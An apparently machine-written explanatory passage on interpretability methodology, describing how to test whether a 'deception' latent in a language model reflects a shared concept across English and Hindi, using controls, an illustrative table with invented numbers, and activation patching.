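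Success is also ambiguous, because training data contains many translated texts and a model may have learned to link particular phrases without having a general concept. Learning from translations is fine, as people do it too, but the link should extend to new sentences. Texts that native speakers wrote independently, about events after the model's training, therefore make a better test than translations of famous passages. Comparing unrelated texts in the same two languages shows how much overlap to expect anyway, and testing a network with random weights shows how much comes from shared names, numbers and punctuation.

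Even a latent that passes all these tests may have the wrong label, because related concepts also survive translation. Suppose a researcher finds that a "deception" latent is active on the following shares of texts (the numbers are invented):

| | Lies | Sarcastic remarks | Plain true statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 80% | 5% |
| English, reworded | 85% | 75% | 5% |
| Hindi | 80% | 70% | 5% |

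The first column seems to confirm the label in both languages. As in the matrix for deception and sarcasm, only the sarcastic texts show that the latent may track untrue statements in general, and adding more languages would not have shown this.

She could test whether the model uses the latent in both languages by patching it between matched stories in each. If patching changed the model's judgement of the speaker only in English, the model would probably be using the latent only in English, even though it is active in both languages.
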